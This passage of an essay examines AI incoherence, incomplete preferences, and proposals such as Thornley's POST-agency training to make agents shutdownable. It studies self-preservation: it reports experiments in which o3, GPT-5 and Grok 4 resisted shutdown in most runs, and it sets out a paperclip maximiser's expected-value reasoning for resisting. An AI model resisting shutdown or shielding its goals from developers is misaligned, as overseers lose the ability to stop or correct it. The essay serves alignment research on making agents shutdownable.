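Caution about repairing incoherence should depend on the kind of repair. If an AI has two estimates of the same drug's price, correcting one of them doesn't affect its goals. If it has cyclic preferences, it can't remove the cycle without giving up something it wants. Bales finds it unclear whether AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, and focuses more on pressure from developers and from competition between systems. A system that protects its goals from its own mistakes might also protect them from changes by its developers.

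### Whether people can count on incoherence

Incoherence could limit a dangerous AI system by making it wasteful, or by giving people a way to exploit it. Neither seems reliable.

Waste from incoherence stops an AI's growth only if it cancels out the AI's returns. An AI with returns of 50% a year would have to lose a third of its wealth every year to stop growing, while one with returns of 5% would have to lose only about 4.8%. A more productive system can therefore be much more incoherent and still grow. Humans are also inconsistent, and this hasn't prevented them from dominating other species.

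Conflicting preferences can still make a system less forceful. AI Impacts gives the example of two drivers who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other, so they make less progress in any direction than either would alone. An AI with conflicting preferences might give people more time to notice a problem. But Grace thinks systems generally become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, so this protection could fade as the system improves.

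People can exploit an AI's inconsistencies only if they find them before the AI removes them. People have some advantages, since they can question copies of a model in private and control its training. But if Yudkowsky is right, a capable system can find any inconsistency that they find. He thinks it may be possible to build a powerful system that stays incoherent, for example by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of computing power. Its designers would then have to stop it from modifying itself or building a more coherent successor, which he expects to be difficult.

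Inconsistency can also make a system less safe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of cases. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

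Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the original experiment is weak evidence that models would resist a clear, well-explained request. That seems right, but a model that shuts down only when the request is worded the right way is still a problem, because people may not have time to find that wording in an emergency.

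### Using incomplete preferences to allow shutdown

Some researchers want to use one kind of incoherence, incomplete preferences, to make AI systems less likely to resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when people shut it down. Even if it is indifferent between working for a day and working for a week, a slight improvement to the week will make it prefer the week, and it may then resist being shut down after a day.

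Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a week in which it earns its user more money to a week in which it earns less. But no improvement would make it prefer a week-long life to a day-long one. This is a preferential gap like the one between the egg and the album, except that no sum of money could close it.

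In Thornley's example, an AI wants to make paperclips and people want to shut it down after its first step. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but becomes much more likely to reach a second step.

| | Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | Paperclips if it stops after step 2 | Chance of reaching step 2 | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

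An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because it expects to make 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. Whether its life is short or long, it makes one more paperclip if it allows shutdown, so it allows shutdown. Thornley compares this agent to someone who wins a free ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. If they have no preference between the flavours, they have no reason to bribe the shop to bias the wheel.

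### Whether such preferences would last

If agents with incomplete preferences lose resources, they might complete their preferences to stop the losses, and this could make them resist shutdown. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, for example by following the rule about options it has already turned down. If it does, money pumps give it no reason to change its preferences.

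The museum that followed this rule gradually came to act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley's agent may avoid a similar drift towards preferring longer lives. A competent agent gives every possible shutdown time some probability, so each option it actually faces includes some chance of every length of life. Thornley argues that the agent therefore has complete preferences between those options, and acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. If so, it never has to decide how much a longer life is worth.

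John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap its topping only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. So John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

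Suppose they agree to drop both vetoes some of the time. Over many pizzas, ten that would have been mushroom become anchovy, and ten that would have been anchovy become pepperoni. They get as many anchovy pizzas as before, but ten more pepperoni and ten fewer mushroom, which both prefer. A single agent with the same incomplete preferences could gain in the same way by changing its own preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that plans to use incomplete preferences for safety will fail unless someone finds a way around this.

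*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes this and presents theorems to show that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. Much depends on what an agent does when it lacks a preference. John and David keep the pizza they have and so miss good swaps, whereas Thornley's agent chooses at random. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that John and David think ahead when making the agreement but not when trading, and that the agreement may fail if they expect different offers. Their argument shows how some agents could gain from completing their preferences, but it doesn't show that Thornley's agent would.

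A greater threat may come from the people who use these systems. Thorstad argues that Thornley's approach imposes a high "safety tax", meaning that it makes a system safer but reduces its performance. He discusses an experiment from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated agents collect coins and can press a button to delay their shutdown. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects two, while an agent trained to choose at random between short and long runs collects 1.5 on average. If the long run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the other would average 50.5.

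The second agent loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer long runs to short ones, but its user ends up with fewer coins. Thornley's agents might not choose at random in real use, but they would still give up nothing to keep running, however much they could achieve with more time.

The government with the health budget might gladly accept this disadvantage in return for an AI that it can always turn off. An investment firm would find it harder to accept, because a rival whose AI protects itself from interruptions could take its business. An AI with no rival would not face this competition, but people would have to rely on its training, which they could no longer correct if the AI resisted.

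Early tests of this training are encouraging but limited. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tried it on simple agents, giving them less reward if they kept choosing runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues applied it to four language models and tested them in unfamiliar situations where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. According to their summary, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in conventionally trained models. The difference was 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where the models had little to gain from influencing shutdown. An AI with large resources could have a lot to gain, so the smaller reduction may better indicate how much this training would change its behavior.

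Wealth could also weaken the proposal by making the loss from resisting shutdown small relative to what the AI has. Thornley's proof covers only cases where the agent loses something by resisting shutdown. In theory, losing one paperclip is enough, even for an AI that makes billions of them. In practice, the AI has to notice the loss and respond to it consistently, and current models often respond inconsistently to small differences.

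Developers can check for such failures before they give a system more resources. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work, lets the agent verify that the request is genuine, and tests whether it stops. Developers could use recordings with different amounts of money at stake to find out whether an agent that stops while managing $1,000 also stops while managing $1 billion.
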